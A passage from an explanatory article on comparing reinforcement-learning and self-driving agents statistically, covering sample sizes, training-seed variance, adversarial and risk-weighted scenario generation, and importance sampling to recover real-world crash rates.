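Policies with similar success rates were harder to compare. One policy placed a carrot on a plate in 68 percent of trials and another in 76 percent, but 100 trials of each were not enough to tell them apart. If those were the true rates, the tester would have to allow for about 500.

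The closest of these experiments to a rare-collision test was a simulated cube-stacking task in which one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3 percent of runs. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 1 percent, STEP needed 225 runs per policy to tell them apart. The statistical problem would be the same for one agent that never crashes and another that crashes in 3 percent of scenarios, but that gap is still far larger than the 0.4 points between A and B.

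STEP treats the two agents' results as separate random draws, so it doesn't benefit from shared scenarios as McNemar's test does. It also can't separate agents whose results don't differ. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to graded outcomes, such as total reward, with a test called N-SCORE. One pendulum-balancing task was so easy that SAC and TD3, two reinforcement-learning algorithms, earned the maximum reward in every run, and 1,000 runs per agent were not enough to separate them. On a simulated four-legged robot, N-SCORE separated the same two algorithms after 13 runs.

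An undecided test does not show that two agents are equally good. To show that, a tester has to name a margin and demonstrate that the difference between the agents lies within it. Sheng and colleagues used a margin of 5 percentage points and required the whole 90 percent confidence interval to fit inside. That margin may be reasonable for a task that the robot fails half the time, but it is too wide to be useful for A and B on ordinary scenarios. Hazards make up only 2 percent of those scenarios, so even an agent that crashed in every hazard would be within 5 points of a perfect one.

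Comparing more than two agents increases the chance of finding a false difference. Six agents form 15 pairs. If all six were equally safe and the 15 tests were independent, a 5 percent false-alarm rate in each test would give a 54 percent chance of at least one false difference. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the 15 pairs, but A and B would then need about 7,100 runs each instead of about 3,900.

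*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials needed to rank agents. When its method settles one pair, it transfers that pair's share of the allowed error to the undecided pairs. It also chooses which agent to run next and can return a partial ranking if the tester stops early. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to 50 percent fewer robot trials than other methods that limit the chance of a wrong ranking.

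### Two trained agents are not two algorithms

A company deciding which of two trained agents to put on the road only needs to compare those two. It doesn't matter whether one came from a lucky training run, because the company will deploy that particular agent. But a researcher who wants to know whether SAC generally produces safer drivers than PPO needs several agents trained with each algorithm, since a single agent's results could be due to a lucky run.

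Suppose the researcher trains *k* agents with an algorithm and tests each on *n* scenarios. If the runs are independent, the uncertainty in the algorithm's average collision rate is roughly:

variance = *V*<sub>train</sub> / *k* + *V*<sub>test</sub> / (*k* × *n*)

*V*<sub>train</sub> measures how much the true collision rates of separately trained agents differ, and *V*<sub>test</sub> measures the randomness of a single test run. Adding scenarios reduces only *V*<sub>test</sub>, so reducing *V*<sub>train</sub> requires more training runs.

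Suppose two algorithms both produce agents that crash in 20 percent of hazardous scenarios on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between training runs. A researcher trains one agent with each algorithm and tests both agents on 100,000 hazardous scenarios. This measures each agent's collision rate to within a few tenths of a percentage point, but the two rates will typically differ by several points because of luck in training. The test will almost certainly show a highly significant difference between the agents, even though the algorithms are equally good.

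The same caution applies to the 13 runs that separated SAC from TD3. Snyder and colleagues do not say in their main text how many times they trained each algorithm, so the result is safest to read as a comparison of trained agents rather than of the algorithms. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed results on Atari 100k, a set of video games with limited training. Several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

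A sound comparison of algorithms uses one score per training run, even if that score combines results from many scenarios. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026), which studies agents that learn a series of tasks, compares methods on the same seven random seeds, taking the difference between two methods' scores for each seed. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test compares the observed average difference with the averages produced by all 128 ways of assigning signs to the seven differences.

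This also limits what we can conclude from a few training runs. With seven seeds, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or about 0.016. With five seeds it is 2/32, or about 0.06, so this test could not reach 5 percent significance even if one algorithm won on all five seeds by a wide margin. Testing each agent on a million more scenarios would not change that.

Testing in hazardous scenarios instead of ordinary ones greatly reduces the number of test runs needed per agent, but comparing two algorithms still requires just as many agents. If agents differ only in the hazardous 2 percent of scenarios, the switch multiplies both the gap between the algorithms and the differences between training runs of the same algorithm by 50.

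## How can the test scenarios be chosen?

A tester who uses only hazardous scenarios can tell two agents apart in dozens of runs instead of thousands, but first has to find out which scenarios are hazardous. There are several ways to do this.

| Strategy | What it needs | What it produces | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic replay | Recordings of real traffic | Scenarios that really happened, about as often as they happen | Rare hazards |
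| Uniform sampling | A range for each variable | An even spread over the range | Hazards that fill only a small part of the range |
| Grid search | A range, a step size and a very large number of runs | A map of the hazardous regions | Hazards that fall between grid points |
| Hand-written rules | Expert knowledge | Repeatable scenarios that are easy to explain | Dangers that the experts didn't think of |
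| Search for failures | A simulator and, ideally, a measure of how close a run came to failure | Individual failures | Milder scenarios and, often, other kinds of failure |
| Learned risk-weighted density | A simulator, a risk score and an agent to train against | An endless supply of scenarios, with riskier ones more frequent | Hazards that affect only agents unlike the one used in training |
| Sampling by risk level | A formula for how hard a scenario is | A chosen number of scenarios at each level | Failures in scenarios that the formula rates as trivial |

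Testers can combine these strategies, for example by searching for failures near recorded scenes. They can also pick scenarios that were difficult for several trial agents, or recordings with a lot of interaction between road users.

### Recordings, random draws, grids and rules

Recorded traffic is realistic but mostly uneventful. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Waymo study that picked out 11 rare kinds of scenario from 6.4 million miles of driving, including flocks of birds crossing the road and out-of-control motorcycles. Together, these scenarios made up 0.03 percent of the data.

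A tester can filter the recordings for risky scenes. A common filter is time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept their current speed and direction. It takes little computation, but it covers only two road users at a time and uses a fixed threshold, so it can miss hazards that develop among several vehicles. Xiong and colleagues trained a model to predict a scene's risk from a short stretch of its history. On one dataset it reached an AUC of 0.792, meaning that a randomly chosen hazardous scene scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 79 percent of the time. The model is useful for deciding which recordings to examine first, but it would still rank many hazardous scenes low.

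Replayed vehicles also can't react to the tested agent, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. If the agent brakes where the human driver did not, a replayed car behind may drive into it.

Uniform sampling requires no recordings and no theory of which scenarios are dangerous. It works well enough when hazards are common, but most of the scenarios sampled at the junction that Ding and colleagues studied were harmless.

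A grid search covers the same range systematically, but the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each of the cyclist's four numbers, the grid has 100 million scenarios. At one simulation per second, running them all would take more than three years. Adding a second cyclist would square the number of scenarios. With only two variables, though, the grid has 10,000 scenarios and may well be the simplest choice.

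Hand-written rules rely on expert knowledge instead of computing time. The rules that Ding and colleagues tested came from the CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge and started the cyclist moving when the car reached a certain place. The rules did not adapt to the car's route, and how well they worked varied a lot between routes.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing treats the search for failures as a reinforcement-learning problem. An adversary controls the uncertain parts of the environment, such as the wind or a pedestrian's movements, and learns to make the tested system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely failure rather than any failure, because an adversary with enough freedom can nearly always cause one. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the agent's lane too late for any driver to avoid it.

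If *x*<sub>t</sub> is the disturbance at step *t* and *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the simulation, the adversary tries to maximise

*p*(*x*<sub>0</sub> | *s*<sub>0</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>) × … , provided that the run ends in a failure.

Its reward has three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
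- If the run ends without a failure, it loses points in proportion to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary gets the highest reward by causing a failure through a likely series of events. It uses the miss distance to identify which unsuccessful attempts came close. Without that, every run that ended safely would look equally bad and the search would take much longer.

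Adaptive stress testing is a black-box method. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator only has to report how likely the chosen disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. Lee and colleagues reduce the requirements further by letting the adversary choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds produce the same events, so the search can return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

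This made it possible to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close, even though Lee and colleagues had the software only as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of them. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first alert. Others required a pilot to first manoeuvre against the instruction, which pilots normally don't do, so the most likely failure in a given encounter can still be very unlikely.

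The 18 percent is not a failure rate, because the encounters came from a model of aircraft already likely to get too close, and the search then looked for the worst plausible way each one could develop. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters.

Later work made the search more efficient. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that an adversary trained by deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the tree search used for aircraft, with less effort. *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Moss, 2021), a Stanford course project, added a learned prediction of failure to the adversary's reward. In one setting, this raised the share of runs that ended in a crash from 0.4 percent with the ordinary search to between 11 and 15 percent, even though the predictor had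 learned from only three crashes. Results varied greatly between repetitions, with standard deviations at least as large as the averages.

A list of one agent's failures doesn't help much in comparing that agent with another. Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version that runs the system under test and a baseline in parallel simulations. The adversary is rewarded when the system under test fails and penalized when the baseline fails, so it searches for scenarios in which only the system under test fails. They applied it to ACAS X, with the older system TCAS as the baseline.

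Differential search is a good way to find where a new version has become worse, but by design it looks only for scenarios in which the new version fails and the old one does not. It could produce a long list of encounters in which only ACAS X fails, even though ACAS X had 17 to 54 percent fewer near collisions than TCAS across three large sets of simulated encounters. A tester who wants to compare two agents this way should at least search in both directions, and even then the number of failures found for each agent depends partly on how well each search went.

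### Learning a risk-weighted distribution

Ding and colleagues wanted a source of scenarios with many levels of risk, not just a list of crashes. To train their generator, they first give each scenario a risk score based on the smallest distance between the car and the cyclist during the run:

*r*(*x*) = exp(−smallest distance)

If the distance is in metres, a gap of 1 metre scores 0.37, a gap of 3 metres scores 0.05 and a gap of 10 metres scores 0.00005. The score falls so steeply that scenarios with gaps of 10 and 30 metres count as almost equally safe. The score also doesn't depend on speed, so a cyclist who rides slowly beside the car can score as high as one who narrowly escapes a serious crash.

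Choosing scenarios by distance alone would favour encounters that never happen on real roads. To discourage these, Ding and colleagues trained a separate model, the prior, on the recorded cyclists from German junctions. It gives a scenario a higher value *q*(*x*) the more common such cyclists are in the recordings.

The two values are then added to give the scenario's weight:

*w*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *β* × *q*(*x*)

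The designer chooses *β*, which sets how much realism counts relative to risk. Because the formula is a sum, a scenario can get a high weight if it is either risky or realistic. A very dangerous cyclist who never appears in the recordings still has some weight, and so does a very common but harmless one. Multiplying the two values would give a high weight only to scenarios that are both risky and realistic, which is closer to what a tester would need to predict crashes on the road. The sum has the advantage of keeping milder scenarios in the test.

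The generator learns from these weights by weighted maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood adjusts a model to make the examples it has seen as probable as possible. The weighted version makes some examples count more than others by maximising

sum, over all collected scenarios, of *w*(*x*) × log *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability the generator assigns to scenario *x*. Suppose the training data contain three scenarios, each equally often, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sum is largest when the generator produces them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. If the data contained the third scenario six times as often as each of the others, the generator would produce it 40 percent of the time despite its low weight. The result therefore depends on which scenarios the training process collects, as well as on how risky they are.

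Ding and colleagues compared this generator with one trained only on risky examples, all given equal weight. The equal-weight generator concentrated on the most dangerous scenarios. The weighted generator also produced milder ones, and the logarithm of a scenario's probability rose roughly linearly with its risk.

The generator is a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns random numbers from a bell curve into scenarios through a reversible calculation. It also receives the car's planned route, so it can place the cyclist differently for left and right turns. After training, the tester can narrow the bell curve to get more of the generator's most probable, and therefore riskiest, scenarios. For the test of the six agents, Ding and colleagues reduced the curve's standard deviation from 1 to 0.2, so the agents faced a more dangerous mix of scenarios than the one the generator had learned.

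### How the sampler moves on

To train the generator, Ding and colleagues needed examples of dangerous scenarios, which uniform sampling rarely produces. A sampler that only moves towards higher risk finds some quickly but then tends to keep sampling near them. If it first finds cyclists who enter from the left, it can keep collecting slight variations of that encounter and never reach cyclists who enter from the right.

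Their adaptive sampler looks for scenarios with a high exploration value:

*c*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) − *γ* × *p*(*x*)

At first, the generator has learned nothing about either kind of cyclist, so the sampler can favor the riskier scenarios. As the generator learns to produce cyclists from the left, *p*(*x*) rises for those scenarios and their exploration value drops, which makes the sampler more likely to choose cyclists from the right. The designer sets *γ*, which controls how strongly the sampler avoids scenarios the generator already produces.

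The simulator's output doesn't directly show which change to a scenario would raise this value, so the sampler tries several small random changes, runs the simulator for each, and moves in the direction that raised the value most on average.

Ding and colleagues checked this on an artificial problem with four separate regions of high risk. A sampler guided only by risk got stuck in one region. A sampler that also favoured unfamiliar scenarios reached all four, but it wasted samples on unimportant scenarios and collected unbalanced data. The adaptive sampler covered all four regions.

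### Collisions found and simulator runs used

Ding and colleagues compared ways of generating scenarios at the junction by drawing 1,000 scenarios for each of ten routes and counting how often the rule-based car crashed. They also recorded how many simulator runs each method had needed beforehand.

| Method | Simulator runs needed beforehand | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | None | 9% |
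| Hand-written rules | None | 35% |
| Search limited to one type of risk | About 1,000 | 97% |
| The same search, with several types allowed | About 1,000 | 98% |
| Ding and colleagues' generator, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler | About 1,000 | 100% |
| Ding and colleagues' generator, adaptive sampler | About 3,000 | 100% |
| Ding and colleagues' generator, uniform sampler | About 100,000 | 100% |
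| Grid search | 100,000,000 | 100% |

The run counts for the learned methods are rough because the researchers judged by eye when each method had settled. The figure for grid search probably describes only the collisions it found, since a complete grid, like uniform sampling, would contain mostly harmless scenarios.

The adaptive sampler needed about 3 percent as many runs as the uniform sampler to train the same kind of generator. But for this junction, a tester could also draw scenarios uniformly and keep the ones that end in a crash. At a 9 percent collision rate, collecting 1,000 crashes that way takes about 11,000 runs, only a few times as many as it takes to train the generator and draw 1,000 scenarios from it. Training a generator would have a much larger advantage where crashes are rarer. At a collision rate of 0.1 percent, collecting 1,000 crashes by uniform sampling would take about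 a million runs.

All these rates measure how well a method finds collisions for one rule-based car, not how well its scenarios separate different agents. The car served as a surrogate agent, a stand-in that a tester uses to generate scenarios before testing other agents on them. Scenarios that make the surrogate crash every time might be too hard for every agent, or they might depend on a weakness that only the surrogate has. To measure separation, a study would have to run several agents of known, different quality on each method's scenarios and count the runs needed to tell them apart.

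### Why a test should cover several types of risk

A collision rate also doesn't measure how varied the collisions are. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler, which follows estimates of where risk increases, generated only one type of scenario. It matched the adaptive sampler's 100 percent collision rate with a third as many runs, so it looks like the better method from the table alone.

When comparing agents, the variety of dangerous scenarios a search finds can matter more than the collision rate. Suppose dangerous cyclists come from the left or the right. Agent A crashes in 10 percent of the dangerous encounters from the left and 60 percent of those from the right, while agent B crashes in 30 percent of both. If a search finds only cyclists from the left, A will appear to crash a third as often as B. With equal numbers from each side, A crashes in 35 percent of encounters and B in 30 percent,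 so B is slightly safer.

Testing both types of scenario lets the tester report the results separately and see that the agents have different weaknesses. Which agent is safer on the road still depends on how often each type occurs.

A search can fail to find several types even when its model can represent them. Ding and colleagues gave the single-type search a model with several components, one for each possible type. One component soon dominated, because the search collected new examples mainly from the type it was already sampling most.

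Variety can also make scenarios harder to learn from. In one version of their paper, Ding and colleagues report that after the six agents trained on risky scenarios, DQN, DDPG and SAC did slightly better on them, the model-based agent had little to gain, and PPO and A2C did not improve. This last result fits their view that varied scenarios destabilise on-policy training, which both PPO and A2C use.

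### Does favouring risky scenarios always help?

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, compare testing methods that can reach the same scenarios and differ only in how often they draw each one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these methods need the same number of runs on average to reach any given stopping point, such as the first failure.

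The result depends on averaging over every possible system. In a test with two scenarios, X and Y, an agent might crash in neither, both, only X or only Y. If all four kinds of agent are equally common, half of them crash in X and half crash in Y, so trying X first is no better than trying Y first, even if X looks more dangerous.

Real agents don't fit this assumption. A car that hits a cyclist who appears 2 metres ahead will probably also hit one who appears 1.9 metres ahead, and nearly every driver finds both harder than a cyclist 50 metres away. Testers know this much about driving, although Weng and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a black-box tester knows nothing about the system. The theorem is better read as showing that when risk-weighted tests work, it is because agents share weaknesses that the tester's risk score captures. It also doesn't cover tests in which other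 road users react to the agent, because different reactions lead to different situations.

Weng and colleagues note that a test that is hard for one robot may not be equally hard for another. Scenarios generated against a surrogate car that only brakes may be easy for a car that can swerve, so a set that looks risky for the surrogate needs to be tested on other agents before anyone relies on it.

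### Sampling by risk level

A tester can use physics instead of a surrogate to estimate how hard each scenario is. Liu, Wang and colleagues do this in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) with their Behavioral Competency Test, which they compare to a driving test for humans. The test has a separate family of scenarios for each competency, such as handling a car that cuts in or a pedestrian who crosses.

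In the cut-in family, two numbers define a scenario: the distance to the other car when it starts to move over, and the difference in speed. Liu and colleagues work out the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision. If the other car keeps a constant speed, and ignoring reaction time, this is

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × distance)

If a car cuts in 100 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car behind must brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, which is very light braking. At 20 metres it must brake at 2.5, which is firm but ordinary. At 5 metres it must brake at 10, which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road.

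Liu and colleagues use this measure and data on human driving to divide scenarios into five levels: trivial, low, medium, high and infeasible. They test only the middle three, because trivial scenarios require almost no action and a collision is unavoidable in infeasible ones.

Within the middle levels, the method balances coverage and risk by placing test points close together where driving is difficult and far apart where it is easy. It treats passing a scenario as evidence that the agent would also pass similar ones, but over a smaller range when the scenario is harder. An agent that passes every case receives a certificate with a stated confidence level.

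That confidence is justified only if a pass rules out any hidden failure in the surrounding area, as Liu and colleagues assume in the cut-in example. A neural network could violate this assumption if it recognises a car at 20 metres but misjudges it at 21. The certificate is also too coarse to compare agents well. The number of failures at each risk level would separate them better, and the method already sorts the scenarios by risk level.

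Leaving out trivial scenarios is in tension with Liu and colleagues' case for broad testing. They cite a finding that more than 90 percent of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. An agent can therefore fail where a physical formula predicts no difficulty, for instance by braking hard for a shadow. The finding doesn't mean that ordinary situations are more dangerous per mile, because they also make up most of driving. The Driving Intelligence Test, a separate part of the assessment, could reveal some of the failures the formula misses. It puts the agent in continuous simulated traffic and uses importance weights to estimate its crash rate.

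### Keeping scenarios realistic and avoidable

The braking formula works for a single car that cuts in at constant speed. In denser traffic, it is much harder to tell whether a collision was avoidable. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator designed to produce realistic scenarios in which collisions are avoidable.

One scenario generator uses a model trained on recorded traffic to predict each vehicle's next move from among 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning. To create a dangerous scenario, the generator takes over one vehicle near the tested car. At every step, it picks from the model's 20 most probable moves for a human driver the one that brings the vehicle closest to the tested car.

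A second network estimates whether the tested car could still avoid a collision by driving as well as possible. The generator heavily penalizes any move that would make a crash inevitable, so it ranks such a move below any that leaves the crash avoidable. The network learned to make this estimate from 300,000 simulated interactions.

Cui and colleagues check the resulting scenarios in two stages. In the first, the tested car follows its recorded path without reacting, and a collision shows that the scenario contains a real threat. In the second, a planning program drives the car and can respond. The solution rate is the share of scenarios it gets through. A useful generator should score high on both measures, because its scenarios should be dangerous to a car that doesn't react but manageable for one that drives well.

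| Generator, on Waymo recordings | Collision rate without reacting | Solution rate with a reactive planner |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT, an earlier method | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| SaFeR without the avoidability check | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

ADV-BMT's scenarios had the highest collision rate, but the planner failed in two-thirds of them. Adding the avoidability check to SaFeR lowered its collision rate by about 7 percentage points and raised its solution rate by 34 points.

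Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions were theoretically unavoidable. The evidence is too weak to support this, because a better planner might solve a scenario that one planner fails. The comparison may also favour SaFeR, since the same planner drove the car in some of the interactions used to train SaFeR's avoidability network. A fairer check would test the scenarios with several unrelated planners and count a scenario as solvable if any planner avoids a collision.

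To check realism, Cui and colleagues compare the speeds and accelerations of the generated vehicles with those in the recordings. Letting the generator consider 50 moves raised the collision rate slightly, to 79 percent, but roughly tripled the mismatch in speeds. With only 10 moves, the collision rate fell to about 20 percent. Comparing speeds and accelerations can catch vehicles that move in impossible or very unusual ways, but it can't show whether real drivers would behave like the generated vehicles towards another car. Each movement could be normal even if the whole sequence amounts to a driver chasing the tested car.

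Limiting the generator to probable moves may also exclude the mistakes that cause real crashes. Liu and colleagues cite figures that attribute about 41 percent of crashes to recognition errors, such as not noticing another vehicle. A distracted driver's next move may not be among the 20 most probable. Lu and colleagues try to fill this gap with data from human crashes. Their method learns the relative positions and motion of vehicles in dangerous moments. A model of normal driving controls the traffic until a risk appears. The method then adjusts that model to steer the vehicles towards situations like those in the crash data.

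## Can a risk-weighted test still give the failure rate in ordinary use?

A test in which half the scenarios are hazardous produces far more crashes than ordinary driving does. Testers can correct for this with importance sampling if they know how often each scenario appears in the test relative to ordinary driving. The corrected failure rate is right on average, provided the test can produce every kind of scenario in which the agent fails.

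### How the correction works

Suppose scenario *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) in the test. The tester draws scenarios from *q*, runs the agent in each, and gives every failure a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Runs without a failure count as zero. The estimate is the average over all *n* runs:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × sum, over the failed runs, of *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

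If a scenario is ten times as common in the test as on the road, it causes ten times as many failures, but each failure is weighted by a tenth. On average, scenario *x* adds *q*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) to the estimate, where *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, *f*(*x*) is the agent's failure rate in it, and *p*(*x*) is its probability in ordinary use. The *q*(*x*) terms cancel, leaving *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*), the scenario's contribution to the ordinary failure rate.

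The estimate is unbiased if *q*(*x*) is above zero wherever *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) is above zero. This means that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate. The test can leave out scenarios in which the agent never fails without biasing the estimate, but the tester rarely knows for certain which those are.

In the earlier example, agents A and B crash in 10 and 30 percent of hazardous scenarios and never in the others. Hazardous scenarios make up 2 percent of ordinary use and half of the test, so each crash has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. In 137 runs each, A crashes about 7 times and B about 21 times. The weighted failure rates are 7 × 0.04/137, or 0.2 percent, and 21 × 0.04/137, or 0.6 percent, which match the agents' rates in ordinary use. Telling the agents apart with ordinary scenarios would take about 3,900 runs per agent instead of 137.

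The correction can also make a test slower. Suppose both agents also crash in 1 percent of the non-hazardous scenarios. Those scenarios make up 98 percent of ordinary use but only half of the test, so a crash in one of them has a weight of 1.96, as much as 49 crashes in hazardous scenarios. A few such crashes would dominate the estimate. The tester would need about 18,800 runs per agent to tell A from B by their weighted rates, compared with about 13,300 in the ordinary test.

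### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

Importance sampling is an old technique for studying rare events, and researchers had already used it to test how cars handle lane changes. Uesato and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement-learning agents that fail too rarely for their failures to reveal which scenarios are risky. Their method learns to identify risky scenarios from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often.

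They first work out which test distribution would give the least noisy estimate if the tester knew the failure probability *f*(*x*). The noise depends on the sum of *p*(*x*)² × *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all scenarios, which is smallest when

*q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) × √*f*(*x*).

If an agent fails in 1 percent of runs in one scenario and 36 percent in another, and the two scenarios are equally common, the best test draws the riskier one six times as often, not 36 times. Drawing the less risky scenario any less often would give its occasional failures very large weights.

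The best test can therefore consist mostly of mild encounters. In the earlier example, the cyclist crosses well ahead of the car in 99.9 percent of encounters, and 1 in 1,000 of these ends in a crash. In the other 0.1 percent, the cyclist appears close in front of the car, and 40 percent of runs end in a crash. The mild encounter is so common that it causes about 70 percent of all crashes. By the square-root rule, the dangerous encounter should make up only 2 percent of the test, and even this test needs only about a quarter fewer runs than an ordinary one. Importance sampling saves many runs when most failures come from a small set of scenarios in which failure is likely.

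Since *f* is unknown, Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to predict it. The final humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so running it for 300,000 episodes, about as many as its training took, would produce only about three falls. They therefore train the network on failures recorded during the agent's training. The network's inputs are the starting conditions, how far the agent's training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions.

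Their Algorithm 1 then estimates the failure rate as follows:

1. Draw a scenario from *p* and accept it with probability √*f*(*x*), using the network's prediction for *f*. If it is rejected, draw again.
2. Run the agent in the accepted scenario. If it fails, add 1/√*f*(*x*) to a running total.
3. After the planned number of runs, divide the total by that number.
4. Multiply the result by the average of √*f*(*x*) over a very large number of fresh draws from *p*.

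Only the second step runs the simulator. The others run just the network, which takes much less compute. The last step turns the acceptance probabilities into proper importance weights.

If every prediction is wrong by the same factor, the mix of accepted scenarios doesn't change and the estimate is still correct. But the network must predict higher risk for the riskier scenarios, so the method depends on earlier agents failing in ways related to how the final one fails. Uesato and colleagues also let the tester replace the square root with another power. A smaller power spreads the test more evenly across scenarios, which helps when the network underestimates some risks.

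### How many runs did the predictor save?

Uesato and colleagues tried the predictor on their racing and humanoid agents. To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 racetracks or 10,000 starting poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| Task | Agent | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
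| Find one failure | Racing | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate | Racing | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over five agents of each type. The time savings were smaller because the predictor also had to be trained. On the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. The predictor took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training, so the whole process was 61 times faster.

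A simpler alternative was to rerun the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often beat random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent. That agent had learned to handle those starting poses but still fell from others.

The savings are much smaller for estimating a failure rate, because the estimate has to reflect every kind of failure. The run counts also assume a loose standard of accuracy, since they are the number of runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time. A's and B's rates differ by exactly a factor of three, so estimates this rough could easily put them in the wrong order.

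The predictor also helped choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing had left 36 of them tied with no falls. The weighted test soon made the weak versions fall, and the version it selected was expected to last more than three times as many episodes before falling as the version chosen by random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

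### Weighting a whole drive

A racetrack or a starting pose is fixed before the run begins, but in traffic every nearby driver makes new choices throughout the run. The run's weight is the product of the weights of all those choices. If a test made each of 20 moves twice as likely as in real traffic, the run would have a weight of about one in a million. Other runs could have weights far above 1, and a handful of them would determine the estimate.

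Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by changing very few moves. Their simulated motorway traffic normally follows frequencies from recorded human driving. Once per simulated second, the program gives every possible move of each nearby vehicle a criticality:

criticality = probability that a human driver makes the move × probability that the move leads to a crash

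The crash probability comes from a surrogate model of the tested car, because the tester can't inspect how the car makes decisions. The program selects the vehicle whose moves have the highest total criticality. With probability ε, this vehicle moves like a human driver. Otherwise, the program picks the vehicle's move at random, with each move's probability proportional to its criticality.

Suppose a human driver cuts in with probability 0.001, and the surrogate then crashes 10 percent of the time. The driver brakes hard with probability 0.01, and the surrogate then crashes 0.2 percent of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities for each move gives criticalities of 0.0001 and 0.00002, so cutting in gets five-sixths of the adversarial choices. With ε at 0.5, the probability of cutting in rises from 0.001 to about 0.42, and the move has a weight of 0.001/0.42, or about 0.0024. A harmless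 move becomes half as likely and has a weight of 2. No single choice can have a weight above 1/ε, but weights multiply over several choices, so their product can exceed that limit.

Feng and colleagues tested a rule-based car and one trained by deep reinforcement learning. Each test covered 400 metres, and they stopped testing when the margin of error fell to 30 percent of the estimated crash rate. With the program changing less than 2 percent of nearby vehicles' moves, the rule-based car needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, and the trained car needed 23,200 instead of 141 million.

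Before weighting, the trained car crashed in 4.6 percent of tests. In ordinary simulated traffic, it crashed once every 1.54 million miles, or about once in 6 million tests, so the raw rate was nearly 300,000 times too high. After weighting, the rates for all five types of crash matched those from ordinary traffic within the margin of error.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the hand-built rule with a neural network that learns when the traffic should make a dangerous move. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly for this because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from such moments. Their dense version discards them, which removed 99.3 percent of the time steps in one training task, and joins up the critical ones.

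The network is penalized for each crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's importance weight. A large weight means the test produces that kind of crash too rarely, which makes the estimate noisy. Training therefore pushes the traffic to produce it more often. In the basic two-lane experiment, the resulting method matched the ordinary crash rate after 91,000 tests on average instead of 190 million. The researchers also drove a real car on test tracks, where it responded to simulated traffic.

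Shuo Feng, who led both projects, told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the approach could also help validate medical robots and aircraft systems. That would require a good model of how often situations occur in those settings, because the weights depend on *p*. Even in driving, the corrected rate is only as realistic as the traffic model. The 2021 model used recordings from dry motorways in daylight, and the test left out the car's perception, so the corrected rate doesn't account for crashes caused by rain or by failing to detect a pedestrian.

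### Comparing agents that faced different tests

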